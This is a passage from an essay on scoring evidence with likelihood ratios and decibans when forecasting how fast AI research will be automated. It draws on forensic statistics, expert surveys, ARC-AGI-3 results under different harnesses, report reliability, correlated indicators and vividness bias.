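If reasonable people can disagree about the weights, a forecaster might report a range instead of a single ratio of 3.5. Good considered interval-valued probabilities, which have an upper and a lower value, more fundamental than exact ones, and by his own count he had said so in about fifty publications. He used exact values in his survey for simplicity. When Rubin objected that a hypothesis covering several possibilities has no well-defined likelihood, Good agreed that this was true in non-Bayesian statistics. He replied that a Bayesian who works with exact probabilities assumes that the likelihood has an exact value, but this assumption doesn't tell a forecaster how to find that value.

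Some statisticians and philosophers would give no ratio at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism as the view that we should assess evidence only where the likelihoods are completely objective. Royall, one of its best-known supporters, generally compares only hypotheses that give every observation a definite probability. On this approach there is no ratio of F to G, although we could still compare their versions:

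| | Easy code | Hard code |
|---|---|---|
| Coding first | 2.25 | 9 |
| Late surge | 1.25 | 5 |
| Cautious labs | 0.75 | 3 |

None of these six ratios depends on weights, and five of them favour F. But a strict likelihoodist would reject them too, because the likelihoods are judgements about events that have never happened before. Another way to avoid weights is to compare the best-fitting version of each scenario, which gives 2.25. But this removes the penalty for flexibility, since a scenario with enough versions will always have one that fits.

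Forensic scientists have argued about the same question because courts need to know how far they can rely on an expert's ratio. In *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, Taroni, Bozza and colleagues argue that an expert should report a single value, because a probability measures one person's belief. You can find your probability of rain tomorrow by comparing a bet on rain with a lottery that offers the same prize, and adjusting the lottery's chance of winning until you have no preference between the two. That chance is your probability, and it is a single number even if it is hard to find.

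Taroni and colleagues account for uncertainty by averaging over it. Suppose a suspect's DNA matches a stain, and none of the 1,000 people in a database has the same profile. An expert who took the database literally would conclude that nobody else has this profile and report an infinite ratio. Taroni and colleagues instead average over all possible frequencies of the profile in the population, weighted by how probable each one is given the database and the suspect. If the expert initially considered every frequency equally probable, their formula gives a match probability of 2/1003 for an unrelated person, and a ratio of about 500.

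They also object that it isn't clear how to multiply prior odds by an interval. This seems the weaker argument, because a forecaster can multiply the odds by both ends of the interval. With prior odds of 0.5, a ratio between 0.75 and 9 gives F a probability between 27% and 82%, though that range may be too wide to be helpful.

Lund and Iyer, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reply that an average reflects the choices of whoever calculated it. Under Bayes' rule, jurors should multiply their prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. They have no reason under the rule to use an expert's ratio instead, unless they have grounds to think the two would be close. Averaging over several statistical models doesn't solve this, because someone else might weight the models differently. Lund and Iyer propose that experts state criteria for a reasonable model, report the range of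 ratios such models produce, and show how the range narrows as the assumptions become stricter.

In an example from Lund and Iyer, an expert measures how strongly glass fragments from a suspect's clothes bend light and compares them with fragments from a broken window. The likelihood ratio depends on how much these measurements vary within one window and between windows. Lund and Iyer had measurements from 49 places on a single window and from 2,269 samples of glass, far more data than anyone has about competing AI scenarios. Many models still fitted the data, and the choice between them substantially affected the ratio.

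More recently, *In Defence of Subjectivity*, by Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, has defended a strict division of labour in which experts supply the likelihood ratio and the court supplies the prior odds. This works well if each side's story has only one version. But the defence may say only that somebody else left the DNA. A brother is much more likely than a stranger to share the suspect's profile, so the ratio depends on how probable the court thinks it is that a brother left it, and a laboratory has no special ability to judge that probability.

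Forecasters who are updating only their own beliefs have to settle on one set of weights, and then a single ratio is all they need. If they publish a ratio for others, they can't know their readers' weights. They can give their own figure, but they should also publish the likelihood for each version of the scenario, as in the table at the beginning of this section, so that readers can calculate a ratio with their own weights.

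### Checking the direction

The range from 0.75 to 9 exaggerates the problem, because its ends require someone to be certain which version of each scenario would occur. If reasonable people instead give the coding-first version between 30% and 70% of F's weight, and divide the rest between the late surge and the cautious labs in the same proportion as before, F's likelihood is between about 0.56 and 0.76. If they give the easy-code version between 10% and 60% of G's weight, G's likelihood is between 0.13 and 0.28. The ratio then runs from 2.0 to 5.8, so they can still disagree about how strong the evidence is, but all of them should move towards F.

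Changing the weights can reverse the direction of the update only if some version of G gives the reading a higher likelihood than some version of F. A reversal is possible here because the reading is less probable with cautious labs (0.3) than with easy code (0.4). But a forecaster would have to give easy code more than two thirds of G's weight and coding first less than a sixth of F's. Anybody who finds both weightings plausible has a good reason to reject the update and can state it exactly.

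Other indicators fail this test. One example is whether a leading lab will employ more researchers at the end of 2027 than at the start. Under F, the lab might hire more people because AI has made each of them more productive, or fewer because AI has replaced them. Under G, it might hire more people because they are the bottleneck, or spend the money on chips instead. Suppose growth in headcount has a likelihood of 0.8 or 0.2 in the two versions of F, and 0.9 or 0.4 in the two versions of G. With equal weights, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, slightly in favour of G. If the version with more productive researchers gets 70% of F's weight and the version with more spending on chips gets 70% of G's, the ratio is 1.13, slightly in favour of F. Both sets of weights are reasonable, so a commentator who presents a hiring boom as evidence that human steering still matters is mostly reporting a private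 opinion about how to weight the versions. If the direction of the update isn't the same under every reasonable set of weights, neither camp should expect the reading to persuade the other.

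## Where can the numbers come from?

The likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.2 for the code-change indicator are invented. Anyone who wants to use the indicator in practice needs real ones, which can come from people's own judgement, surveys of experts, simulations, past technologies or language models.

### Judging the ratio directly

I. J. Good thought people might find it easier to judge a likelihood ratio than the two likelihoods behind it. Fairfield and Charman came to the same view when they tried to score evidence about politics. A reading that doesn't fit a hypothesis has a low likelihood under it, but few people can tell whether that likelihood is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. It is easier to say how much more surprising the reading would be under one hypothesis than under the other.

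Using the ratio also removes irrelevant details. Suppose a lab's research director tells a reporter that AI now chooses most of the lab's experiments. The chance of that director saying those exact words to that reporter on that day is tiny under any scenario. But the exact wording, the reporter and the day make the statement less probable by about the same factor under F and G, so they cancel out.

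In Fairfield and Charman's procedure, the analyst imagines living in a world where each hypothesis in turn is true, and picks the hypothesis that fits the reading best. The likelihood under that hypothesis is usually large enough to estimate. The analyst then judges how many decibans less probable the reading would be under each rival, and calculates the small likelihoods from that. For the mass dismissal of researchers, a forecaster might start with 2% under F and judge the dismissal 13 decibans less probable under G, which gives 0.1%.

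Fairfield and Charman call the units decibels and compare them with sound to make the scale familiar. A pin drop is about 10 decibels, a quiet bedroom 30 and an ordinary conversation 60. They suggest 30 decibels, the difference between the bedroom and the conversation, for evidence that strongly favours one hypothesis.

### A tax reform in Chile

They tried this on a case from Fairfield's own research. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax benefit for certain shareholders, who belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population. The right-wing opposition had a majority in the senate and normally defended such benefits, but it voted for abolition. Fairfield attributed this to public pressure from the president. The right's presidential candidate had been blaming the government for inequality, and the president publicly challenged him to help abolish the benefit.

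One of the six pieces of evidence is that centre-left governments had discussed abolishing the benefit several times between 1990 and 2001, and had dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman scored it like this:

| Why the right agreed in 2005 | Likelihood of the earlier failures | Weight in favour of the president's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The president's challenge | 20% | |
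| The right's wealthy supporters had less left to lose | 10% | 3 decibans |
| Chile's stable institutions encourage compromise | 0.02% | 30 decibans |
| The right gives the typical voter what they want | 0.02% | 30 decibans |

Chile had the same institutions in the 1990s, so if they produced the agreement in 2005, they should have produced one earlier. The 2005 agreement is much more likely under the theory about wealthy supporters. A reform in 1998 had closed the benefit to newcomers, so the amount at stake was shrinking, and the right could have stopped caring about it by 2005. But it could just as easily have stopped caring a few years before or after, so this explanation gets half the likelihood. Fairfield and Charman admit that the 20% is somewhat arbitrary, and only the ratios affect the comparison.

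Over all six pieces of evidence, the president's challenge beats its closest rival by 115 decibans, or about 300 billion to one. That is far too much confidence to get from some interviews, congressional documents and newspaper articles. Much of it comes from giving strong evidence 30 decibans. In the guide for doctors quoted earlier, a ratio above 10 is often conclusive, while on the sound scale a ratio of 10 is a pin drop. Comparing evidence to sound helps people be consistent, but it gives them no basis for deciding how large a ratio should be. The total shouldn't be taken literally, but the conclusion would hold even if every weight were a third as large, because the total would still be 38 decibans.

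### Checking a judgement against itself

Nobody can look up the correct ratio, but some sets of judgements can't all be correct. One check is Turing's rule that the ratios for F must average 1 if G is true. Another check adds a third scenario, the stall. If a reading is four times as probable under F as under G, and twice as probable under G as under the stall, it must be eight times as probable under F as under the stall. In decibans, 6 plus 3 must equal 9. A forecaster can judge all three pairs separately to test how consistent their judgements are.

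Fairfield and Charman also rescored the Chilean evidence in a different order. The order shouldn't matter, as long as each score takes account of the evidence before it. On their first attempt, the likelihood of the whole set differed between the two sequences by several orders of magnitude under some of the hypotheses. They then adjusted both sets of numbers until the two roughly matched. Since they kept most of the ratios the same in both orders, the final agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

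They would have accepted a discrepancy of 3 decibans, so Good's claim that people can perceive a single deciban looks optimistic for evidence this messy. The method is also laborious. The analysis of this one reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered three other cases as well. Fairfield and Charman report that a day or two of workshops is not enough to teach the method.

### Forecasts made inside a scenario

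Instead of relying on one person's imagination, a forecaster can use surveys that ask many people what they would expect if a particular scenario came true. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did this with 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

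- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator, and can do almost all such jobs that take five days.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts similar scenarios to a panel of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026, which asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by 2050 if progress is rapid and a 1% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is therefore

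0.05 / 0.01 = 5

or 7 decibans in favour of rapid progress. The absence of a catastrophe has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.99, or 0.96, which is less than 0.2 decibans the other way.

The arithmetic is easy, but a ratio of two medians may not be anybody's opinion. Suppose three experts give a catastrophe these probabilities:

| | If rapid | If slow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Expert B | 20% | 1% | 20 |
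| Expert C | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Median | 5% | 1% | 1 |

The medians of 5% and 1% again give a ratio of 5, but two of the three experts think the pace of AI makes no difference. Survey organisers can avoid this mismatch by calculating each person's ratio before taking the median.

A catastrophe would also be a useless indicator of AI progress, because people would hardly need it to tell them how capable AI had become. Most of the other published forecasts have a milder form of the same problem:

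| Median expert forecast | If slow | If rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Share of US adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

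The figure for the share of adults in the labour force comes from the economists' forecast. The figures for deaths and life expectancy come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In the same survey, global life satisfaction barely separates the scenarios. Most groups expected it to rise from 5.44 out of 10 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however AI develops.

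Only the cybercrime figures will be known before 2030, when the scenarios resolve. Even so, the cybercrime forecasts don't provide a likelihood ratio, because they are medians and don't show how uncertain the forecasters are. The median forecast under rapid progress is $31 billion in 2026, so losses above that have a likelihood of 0.5 if progress is rapid. If the slow-progress forecast of $25 billion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $8 billion, the likelihood under slow progress is 0.23 and the ratio is 2.2. If the standard deviation is $3 billion, the ratio is 22.

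### Getting a ratio from percentiles

Karger and colleagues asked for high and low forecasts as well as medians, which makes it possible to estimate a proper ratio. The economists' combined forecasts imply a 10% chance that US economic growth will average more than 4.56% a year over 2025–2029. If progress is rapid, their median forecast is 3.3%, and the combined forecasts give a 10% chance of more than 6.42%. Drawing a bell curve through those two points gives growth above 4.56% a likelihood of about 0.30 under rapid progress. Since rapid progress has a 14% chance,

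0.10 = 0.14 × 0.30 + 0.86 × P(R | not rapid)

and so P(R | not rapid) is about 0.067. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.067, or roughly 4.5, which is 6.5 decibans in favour of rapid progress. Growth below 4.56% is 1.2 decibans against it.

The estimate depends on the shape of the curve, and "not rapid" combines the slow and moderate scenarios. But the result is plausible: a boom would be fairly good evidence of rapid progress, and ordinary growth would be very weak evidence against it.

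Ordinary growth, like other economic statistics, is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving because economists who imagine the same AI still expect very different economies. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how capable AI would become. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes only 5.2% of the variance to differences between scenarios.

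These surveys have other weaknesses. Of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted, only 147 finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. The scenarios can also go out of date. AI may already have reached the slow scenario's 2030 level in software, since Wiblin's tasks of 12 to 24 hours are longer than a day's work. Forecasters now need to distinguish moderate from rapid progress, but the panel's published summaries mostly compare rapid with slow.

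Some surveys ask for the probability of the hypothesis given the indicator, instead of the reverse. METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how probable it is that AI progress becomes more than three times faster if AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Each answer is a posterior probability, so it gives a likelihood ratio only when combined with the same person's prior probability.

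### Simulations and past technologies

Someone with a quantitative model of AI progress could run it thousands of times on F's assumptions and thousands of times on G's, and count how often the reading appears. The scikit-learn example does this on a small scale with a simulated disease. Rare readings need many runs. A mass dismissal with likelihoods of 0.02 under F and 0.001 under G should appear in about 20 of 1,000 runs under F and one of 1,000 under G. But there is a 37% chance that it won't appear under G at all, which would make the ratio look infinite. More runs would reduce that risk but wouldn't correct wrong assumptions in the model.

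History offers real frequencies, but very few of them. Many of the economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected AI to affect growth slowly because electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. Suppose the indicator is whether AI clearly raises productivity within ten years of its arrival. None of the three earlier technologies did so. If every frequency was equally probable to begin with, the assumption in the DNA example, then the chance of a quick gain from the next such technology is

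(0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20%

So even if a quick gain were certain in a rival scenario where AI is nothing like those technologies, seeing one would have a likelihood ratio of at most 5, because there are only three precedents. With 20 precedents and no quick gains among them, the limit would be 22.

Precedents also supply only one of the two likelihoods. They suggest what to expect if AI resembles earlier technologies. People who believe in F usually think AI is different, because electric motors and cars did not do the research that improved them. The likelihood under F has to come from somewhere else, such as judgement or a model.

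The economists' survey and the historical record are also not separate sources, because many of the economists made their forecasts by thinking about the same three technologies.

### Asking a language model

A language model can produce likelihoods for hundreds of readings in a few minutes, but they may not be consistent with one another. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this consistency in models from five families. They had GPT-4o write sets of rival propositions and pieces of evidence in ten categories. They then measured the probability each model assigned to the words of a proposition before and after it was given the evidence, and to the words of the evidence when it was given the proposition.

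Bayes' theorem says that the change in a model's log-odds between two propositions should equal the logarithm of its own likelihood ratio. Over 6,460 comparisons, the two were related but far from equal:

| Model | Parameters | Correlation | Actual change per unit of expected change | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small | 0.14 billion | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2, largest | 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
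| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were generally more consistent, but all of them updated too little. When Qwen's own likelihoods implied an extra 10 decibans, it typically updated by about 5, and in about a quarter of cases it updated in the wrong direction. The correlation doesn't show that the updates were too small, since a model that always updated by exactly half the right amount would still score 1. Imran and colleagues suspect that the models updated too little partly because the sentences of evidence were so much less probable than the propositions.

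These models were trained only to predict text, and all were tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the models a forecaster would use now. More recent evidence on accuracy, which is a separate question, is encouraging. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the plans for economic studies and asked them to predict the size of the effects. Across 3,068 predictions based on 39 papers, the errors were small. Those predictions could be checked against the studies' results, but nobody has the results for F and G.

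Forecasters can run a simple version of the consistency test. Suppose a model gives F a probability of one third, and gives a positive reading a probability of 0.7 if F is true and 0.2 if it is false. In a new conversation, the forecaster tells the model that the reading was positive and asks for the probability of F. If the answer is 50%, the odds have risen by 3 decibans, when the model's own likelihoods imply a rise of 5.4. At least one of its answers must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Asking the same model ten times is not equivalent to asking ten experts, because any mistake it learned in training is likely to appear in all ten answers.

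### A routine for scoring an indicator

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers for revising plans. One example is AI that can complete multiweek software projects by itself, which would call for a rethink of the assumptions behind longer timelines. A trigger like this gives no idea how large the revision should be. A small group can work that out in an afternoon:

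1. **Write down both scenarios**, including the main versions of each and their weights.
2. **Fix the reading and the date.** For example: by the end of 2027, METR reports that an AI system completes at least half of a set of software tasks that take a skilled person two working weeks.
3. **Have several people score it separately.** Each estimates the likelihood under the scenario that fits best and then judges the ratio, for "yes" and for "no", before seeing anyone else's answers.
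4. **Record the middle score and the range**, along with each person's reasons.

Suppose five people score a "yes" at 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 4 decibans in favour of F. The middle score is 1 deciban, a ratio of about 1.3, and the ratios range from 1.1 to 2.5. The scores are low because someone who believes in G could easily expect a "yes" too. If the best models could do tasks of 12 to 24 hours in July 2026, and that length keeps doubling every four months, they will reach 80 hours between February and June 2027. To make the trigger useful, the group would have to choose an earlier date or a much longer project, and score it again.

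The person who gave it 4 decibans may have imagined a version of G in which the trend soon breaks. If so, the group has found something specific to argue about. Fairfield and Charman consider this one of the best reasons to put numbers on evidence.

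## What if the report is unreliable, or several indicators move together?

Almost nobody outside a leading lab can check whether most of its code changes need no human steering. A forecaster at the end of 2027 will be relying on a report from the lab, a journalist or an evaluator, so the relevant likelihood ratio is the one for the report.

That ratio depends on two further numbers. The true-report rate, t, is the probability that the report appears if the lab has reached the milestone. The false-report rate, f, is the probability that it appears if the lab has not. Under F the report can come about either way, so

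P(report | F) = P(R | F) × t + P(not R | F) × f

and the same formula holds for G. Suppose t is 0.95 and f is 0.15, since a lab might use a generous definition of "no steering". Then

P(report | F) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.71

P(report | G) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.31

The ratio falls from 3.5 to about 2.3, and a forecaster who starts at one third should move to 53% instead of 64%.

False reports cause this entire drop in the ratio. If f were zero, t would cancel and the ratio would still be 3.5, even if half of all true reports went missing. Missing reports instead weaken the evidence provided by the absence of a report.

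### The ceiling on a report

Suppose an event is certain under F and impossible under G, so that seeing it would prove F. If we have only a report of the event, the likelihood ratio is t / f, where t is the probability of a report if the event happened and f is the probability of a report if it didn't. With t at 95% and f at 5%, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, or about 13 decibans. This would move a sceptic from 10% to 68% confidence in F, well short of proof. No other event reported at the same rates can give a higher ratio, because P(report | F) can't be above t and P(report | G) can't be below f as long as t is greater than f.

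Reports of rare events can fall far below the ceiling. The mass dismissal of researchers had likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.001, a ratio of 20. Here is what a report of it is worth to a forecaster who gives F one third, with t still at 0.95:

| False-report rate | Ratio for the report | Probability that the dismissal happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 88% |
| 1% | 2.6 | 41% |
| 5% | 1.3 | 12% |

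David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the miracle itself. *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) describes this as an early step towards weighing evidence. Hume's reasoning also applies to the table, where the report is more likely to be true than false only if the false-report rate is below about 0.7%, roughly the probability of the dismissal itself.

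The rate has to be for this particular false report, though, not the source's overall error rate. A news site that gets one story in 20 wrong does not falsely announce a mass dismissal at a given lab once every 20 years.

David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, studied reasoning through several such layers, which he called cascaded inference. Suppose a lab employee has a true-report rate of 0.95 and a false-report rate of 0.15, and a reporter who relies on the employee has the same rates. The published story then has a true-report rate of 0.91 and a false-report rate of 0.27. Its likelihood ratio is 1.8, and no story that came through this chain could have a ratio above 3.4.

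The false-report rate can also differ between scenarios. If human steering remains the bottleneck, a lab may be under more pressure to impress investors. Raising that rate to 30% under G alone would cut the ratio for the original report from 2.3 to 1.7.

### Benchmark scores as reports

A benchmark score can be a false report of an ability. A model that saw the test questions in training may score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. To reduce the rate of such false reports, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, reports top scores only on test sets it does not publish, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

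The latest ARC-AGI test, ARC-AGI-3, requires an AI system to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as a human reference player. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The gap doesn't prove contamination, because the two sets contain different games.

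Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games in July 2026 by putting their own software around two Claude models. They used the second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, which can only raise the total. ARC Prize had not verified the result. A forecaster had good reasons to discount the claim as evidence about the hidden games, where the best verified score was still 7.8%, but not to ignore it. By September, ARC Prize had measured almost 100% on the hidden games for a newer model.

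### One model, two scores

That model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the score depended on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. The standard one carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
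|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ARC-AGI-3 scores in a single column without naming the setups. The scores are 7.78% for GPT-5.6, 99.95% for GPT-6 and 100% for GPT-6.2. The column shows a jump of 92 points in two months, but part of that comes from the change of setup. On the standard setup the jump was 55 points, which is still enormous. The 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra also comes from ARC Prize, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

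To see how much the setup matters to a forecaster, suppose F and G supporters had agreed in the summer to watch whether OpenAI's best model would score at least 90% by the end of November. The likelihoods are invented:

| Setup | Yes under F | Yes under G | Result | Weight in favour of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes | 2 decibans |
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.2 | No | −2 decibans |

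If they had forgotten to specify the setup, each camp could have claimed that the result supported its view. Someone who knows both scores can give a more precise reading, "yes on the adapted setup but no on the standard one". If every model that passes on the standard setup would also pass on the adapted one, the likelihood of this reading is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 under F and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 under G. The ratio is 1, so the reading shouldn't change either camp's confidence in F or G.

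ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which setup is right. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI objects that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software along with the model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a strong example, since the scores rose without any change to the model.

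For a forecast about automated research, the adapted score is probably the better measure of what AI can do, because a lab would give its own AI researchers the best software it had. But after reaching 99.9% in September, that score had almost no room left to rise, so another near-perfect score in November was close to certain under any scenario. The standard score could still have either stalled or risen sharply.

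### Selection by companies and the news

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the 99.9% in its opening summary, next to 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the 99.9% because the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. ARC Prize had published both figures on the day of the launch, so neither was hidden, but the announcement is still selective because a company chooses which of its true results to put first.

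Selection can drain a true report of nearly all its weight. Imagine 20 benchmarks, each with a 30% chance of a big jump this quarter under F and a 10% chance under G, independently of the others. A jump on a benchmark that the forecaster picked in advance has a ratio of 3. But suppose the forecaster hears only about the most striking result of the quarter. The news that "a benchmark jumped" then requires only that at least one of the 20 did:

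P(at least one jump | F) = 1 − 0.7²⁰ = 0.999

P(at least one jump | G) = 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

The ratio is 1.14, or about half a deciban.

The forecaster needs to know how many of the 20 benchmarks jumped. Six would be 13 decibans of evidence for F and two would be 10 decibans for G, but either quarter would produce the same headline about a remarkable leap. Forecasters who can't get the full count can at least name the benchmark they will use before the results come out.

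### When weights add up

The result for those 20 benchmarks depends heavily on their being independent, and real benchmarks rarely are. Two readings are conditionally independent if, once we assume a scenario, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. As Good points out, this has to hold under both hypotheses before we can add the separate weights. Readings that meet this condition can still be related, since two good signs of F will often appear together simply because F produces both.

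When readings are not conditionally independent, the forecaster has to score the second one given the first. Suppose a second leading lab also reaches the code-change milestone, and both reports are reliable. If the two readings are conditionally independent, the combined ratio is 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, and the probability of F rises from one third to 86%. But leading labs use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so once one has reached the milestone, the other probably will too. If the second reading, given the first, has a likelihood of 0.95 under F and 0.80 under G, its ratio is only 1.19. The combined ratio is then 3.5 × 1.19, or about 4.2, and the probability of F rises to 68%.

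The second lab is still worth watching, mainly in case it fails. A failure would have likelihoods of 0.05 and 0.20, which gives 6 decibans in favour of G and more than cancels the first lab's success.

Taking earlier evidence into account can also make a reading stronger. According to Good, the lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued that courts should not admit evidence that a husband battered his wife, because batterers seldom murder their wives. But in a murder trial, we already know that somebody murdered the wife. Using Dershowitz's statistics, Good found that, once we know of the murder, the odds are about 10 to 1 that a husband who battered her about once a year is guilty, before considering any other evidence.

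Fairfield and Charman observe that earlier writers on Bayesian case studies had mentioned the need to score each item given the previous ones, but had not fully done so. This is understandable because each new score requires the analyst to imagine a world in which all the earlier readings have already happened.

### Counting the same thing twice

If the second reading only repeats the first, its likelihood given the first is 1 under every scenario, so its weight is zero. For example, ten newspaper stories copied from one press release count as a single report.

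The repetition is often less obvious. Good warns jurors not to hold it against the accused that they are on trial, because the evidence that put them there will come up again in court. A forecaster who arrived at a prior of one third partly from a statistic about AI-written code at Anthropic should not later count that statistic as new evidence for F. An index of benchmark scores also overlaps with the individual benchmarks, since it already includes their results.

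Even two reporters who investigate separately overlap, because they are reporting the same event. Suppose each has the original rates of 0.95 and 0.15 and their errors are independent. If both report the milestone, the likelihoods are

P(both | F) = 0.7 × 0.95² + 0.3 × 0.15² = 0.64

P(both | G) = 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.20

The two reports together have a ratio of 3.2. Multiplying their separate ratios of 2.3 would give 5.2, which must be wrong, because even knowing for certain that the lab reached the milestone gives a ratio of only 3.5. More reporters can bring the combined ratio closer to 3.5 but can't raise it above that.

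### One release, many records

AI indicators most often move together because somebody has released a better model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over GPT-6 Astra on the overall index and took first place in tests of scientific work, building 3D experiences and robotics. These four results have the same cause, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence for fast progress.

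Suppose a strong new model has a 60% chance of appearing this quarter under F and a 30% chance under G. If it appears, each benchmark has a 90% chance of a new record, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. Given whether the model appears, the benchmark results are independent of each other and of the scenario.

| Benchmarks watched, all with new records | Ratio if treated as independent | Correct ratio |
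|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.0 |

The correct ratio can't go above 2, which is the ratio for the release itself (0.6 / 0.3). The first record suggests a release, the second makes it nearly certain, and the rest add almost nothing. Treating the five records as independent gives nearly 12 decibans instead of 3.

The simplest remedy is to score the release as one reading. A benchmark should then get its own score only if F and G still predict different results on it once we know how good the new model is. Newman's two paths differed in this way, since better mathematics scores fitted both, while reliable work on open-ended tasks fitted mainly the fast one.

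### Interaction terms

Good also defines the interaction between two readings as the weight of both together minus the sum of their separate weights. For the two labs it is 6.2 − 10.9 = −4.7 decibans, so adding the separate weights would overstate the evidence by 4.7 decibans.

Interactions can be positive too. Suppose a lab's headcount falls while its research output rises:

| Reading | Under F | Under G | Weight in favour of F |
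|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount falls | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Output rises | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.0 |

(Weights are in decibans.)

Neither reading is strong evidence alone. A lab might lose staff because it is short of money, or produce more because it has hired people. But under G, a shrinking lab would usually produce less, so a fall in staff alongside a rise in output is hard to explain unless AI is doing more of the work. The interaction is +3.8 decibans, more than the two separate weights combined.

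Three readings can interact in a way that no pair of them reveals, and so can larger sets. Ten indicators form 45 pairs and 120 triples, too many to judge one by one. It is more practical to group indicators that share a cause, score each group as a whole, and look for interactions between groups only where there is a specific reason to expect one.

The forecaster's own errors can also be correlated. Good proposes treating an imprecise weight as a bell curve, because bell curves are easy to add. If a forecaster judges four conditionally independent readings at 3 decibans each, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the total is 12 decibans. The standard deviation of the total is 3 if the errors in judgement are independent, but 6 if the forecaster overrates or underrates all four readings by the same amount.

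## Why do vivid events seem more informative than they are?

A forecaster who overrates several readings by the same amount probably has a reason, possibly that all of them were easy to picture.

Information is vivid if it is concrete, stirs the emotions, concerns something close by and brings an image to mind. Nisbett and Ross gave roughly this definition in *Human Inference* (1980). None of these qualities appears in the likelihood ratio. The fire at the data centre and the mass dismissal of researchers were both vivid, but their ratios were 1 and 20 respectively.

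### Heuer on what analysts notice

Heuer warned CIA analysts that vivid, concrete and personal information affects people more than abstract information that may be much better evidence. What analysts see for themselves impresses them more than a second-hand account, even a more reliable one, and a single case history impresses them more than a table of statistics. He borrowed an example from Nisbett and Ross, in which a person responds to the statistics on smoking by citing a man they know who smoked three packs a day and lived to 99.

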